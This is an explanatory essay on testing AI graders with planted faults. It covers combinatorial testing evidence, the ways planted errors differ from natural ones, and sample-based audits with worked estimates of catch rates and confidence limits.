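*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, reports that a single condition triggered 67% of failures in a NASA data system, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. But testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more, according to the guide. For ten yes-or-no features, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, still reports that nearly all failures involve one to six factors, though Kuhn describes the data from six such studies as "certainly not conclusive".

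### Where language outputs differ from software

Kuhn and colleagues limit their conclusion to software whose inputs have a small set of distinct values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Language outputs don't fit this description well. "Long" and "short" each cover a wide range of answers, and the same fault can be worded in many ways. The order of an answer's points can also matter.

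A single test also tells a developer less about a grader than about an ordinary program. If a program fails whenever two settings occur together, one test of that pair reveals the fault. But a grader that misses a certain kind of broken link 40% of the time may well catch the one example in the test, so each of the six combinations needs many planted errors.

A failure may also appear only when conditions are combined. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. It altered the pictures in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 40 single changes and 400 combinations of one picture change with one question change. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination.

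Wan and Wang then tried sets of 25 combinations that covered every pair of values for four factors: the type and strength of the change to the picture, and the type and strength of the change to the question. These sets exposed only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. The failures they missed must depend on at least three factors, because the sets would have exposed any that depended on only two. Starting with the strongest changes exposed 65% to 68%, and an order based on other models' failures exposed about 80%.

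These experiments tested models that answer questions, not graders, so they apply to grading only by analogy. They suggest that the six combinations are an easy way to vary the planted answers, but that a pass does not prove other combinations are safe. Combinations that graders failed on before deserve extra tests. The six combinations differ in several features, so when one has a low catch rate, the tester should change one feature at a time to find the cause.

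Some combinations are impossible. For example, an answer without numbers can't have a table of figures. According to Serra and colleagues, finding the smallest set of tests becomes much harder once some pairs can't occur. NIST describes knowing the correct result for each test as the most glaring problem in software testing. Planted faults avoid this problem because the tester already knows which versions are faulty.

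### Why planted faults differ from natural ones

A high catch rate on planted faults doesn't guarantee a high catch rate on natural ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) studied a system that answers questions from databases and withholds answers when its confidence score is low. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind.

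| Answers | Share withheld |
|---|---|
| Planted errors for which the system had an exact rule | 100% |
| Planted errors that depended on an LLM judge | 70% to 90%, depending on the kind |
| Wrong answers that the model produced itself | 43.7% |
| Correct answers | 35.7% |

The score's discrimination was only 8 points on natural errors. The planted errors were the kinds the checks were built to catch, while many natural errors came from choosing the wrong column or misunderstanding the question.

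Planted faults can also be tidier than real ones, so a set of them may be unrepresentative even if each looks realistic. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that annotators mistook 83.7% of model-written faulty programs for students' work. But the models' errors were mostly clean mistakes in a single condition or boundary, while 28.3% of the real students' programs fell into a catch-all category.

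In other ways, planted link faults may be harder to catch than natural ones. The four-version test requires both parts to be right, but a model that draws a bad conclusion may also have made a mistake in the figures. An arithmetic specialist could then reject the answer for that mistake and stop the bad conclusion too. A tester who knows the graders' weaknesses may also plant faults where no grader looks.

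A tester can compare planted faults with natural ones directly. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) cut off 100 multiplication attempts just before their first real mistake and generated 10,000 artificial mistakes at that point. Nearly all the real mistakes appeared among the artificial ones. Exact matching is impractical for prose, but a tester could check whether planted and natural link faults include the same types in similar proportions.

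Developers also shouldn't report results on the same planted faults they used to tune the graders. When Dev and colleagues optimised GPT-4o's grading prompt on synthetic answers, the model's average error on real school essays rose from 11.9% to 33.3%.

### Auditing a random sample of real answers

To measure natural faults, a developer needs a random sample of real answers and a panel whose members together are competent in every domain the answers involve. Panel members should judge each answer separately and then confer, without knowing what the automatic graders decided. The developer can then use this one sample to estimate all three factors in the earlier formula for missed faults.

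Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately saves the panel time. Suppose, for illustration, that the graders reject 500 of 10,000 hybrid answers.

| Graders' decision | Answers | Audited | Faulty in audit | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 500 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Accepted | 9,500 | 600 | 12 | 190 |

The estimated catch rate is 200 / (200 + 190), or 51%. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 12 missed faults. The true share of faulty answers among those accepted could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.5%, which would put the catch rate between about 38% and 65%.

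Faults can remain even when every audited item passes. Wan and Wang had two annotators check whether 300 of their altered questions kept their meaning, and all 300 passed. The lower 95% confidence limit on the pass rate was 98.7%, so up to 1.3% of the altered questions could still have been unsound. Similarly, a developer who audited 300 accepted answers and found no faults could still be missing faults in up to 13 of every 1,000. Lowering that figure to 1 in 1,000 would take more than 3,800 audited answers without a fault.

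A rule-based checker is cheaper than a panel and can find some natural faults. Ghafouri used one on 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's own grader had accepted, and it flagged nine. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the laboratory result needed to justify that decision. The benchmark's grader had also accepted all 38 runs with a deliberately skipped test. However, a panel can discover kinds of fault that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

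The panel will miss some faults too. Mixing planted link faults into its sample gives an estimate of the share it catches. Two panels can also audit the same answers independently. If one finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. If both panels tend to overlook the same faults, the true total is higher.

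Naturally occurring faults found in the audit can also improve the four-version test. When the panel finds a faulty link between two sound parts, it can correct only the conclusion to produce a matching sound version of a real answer.
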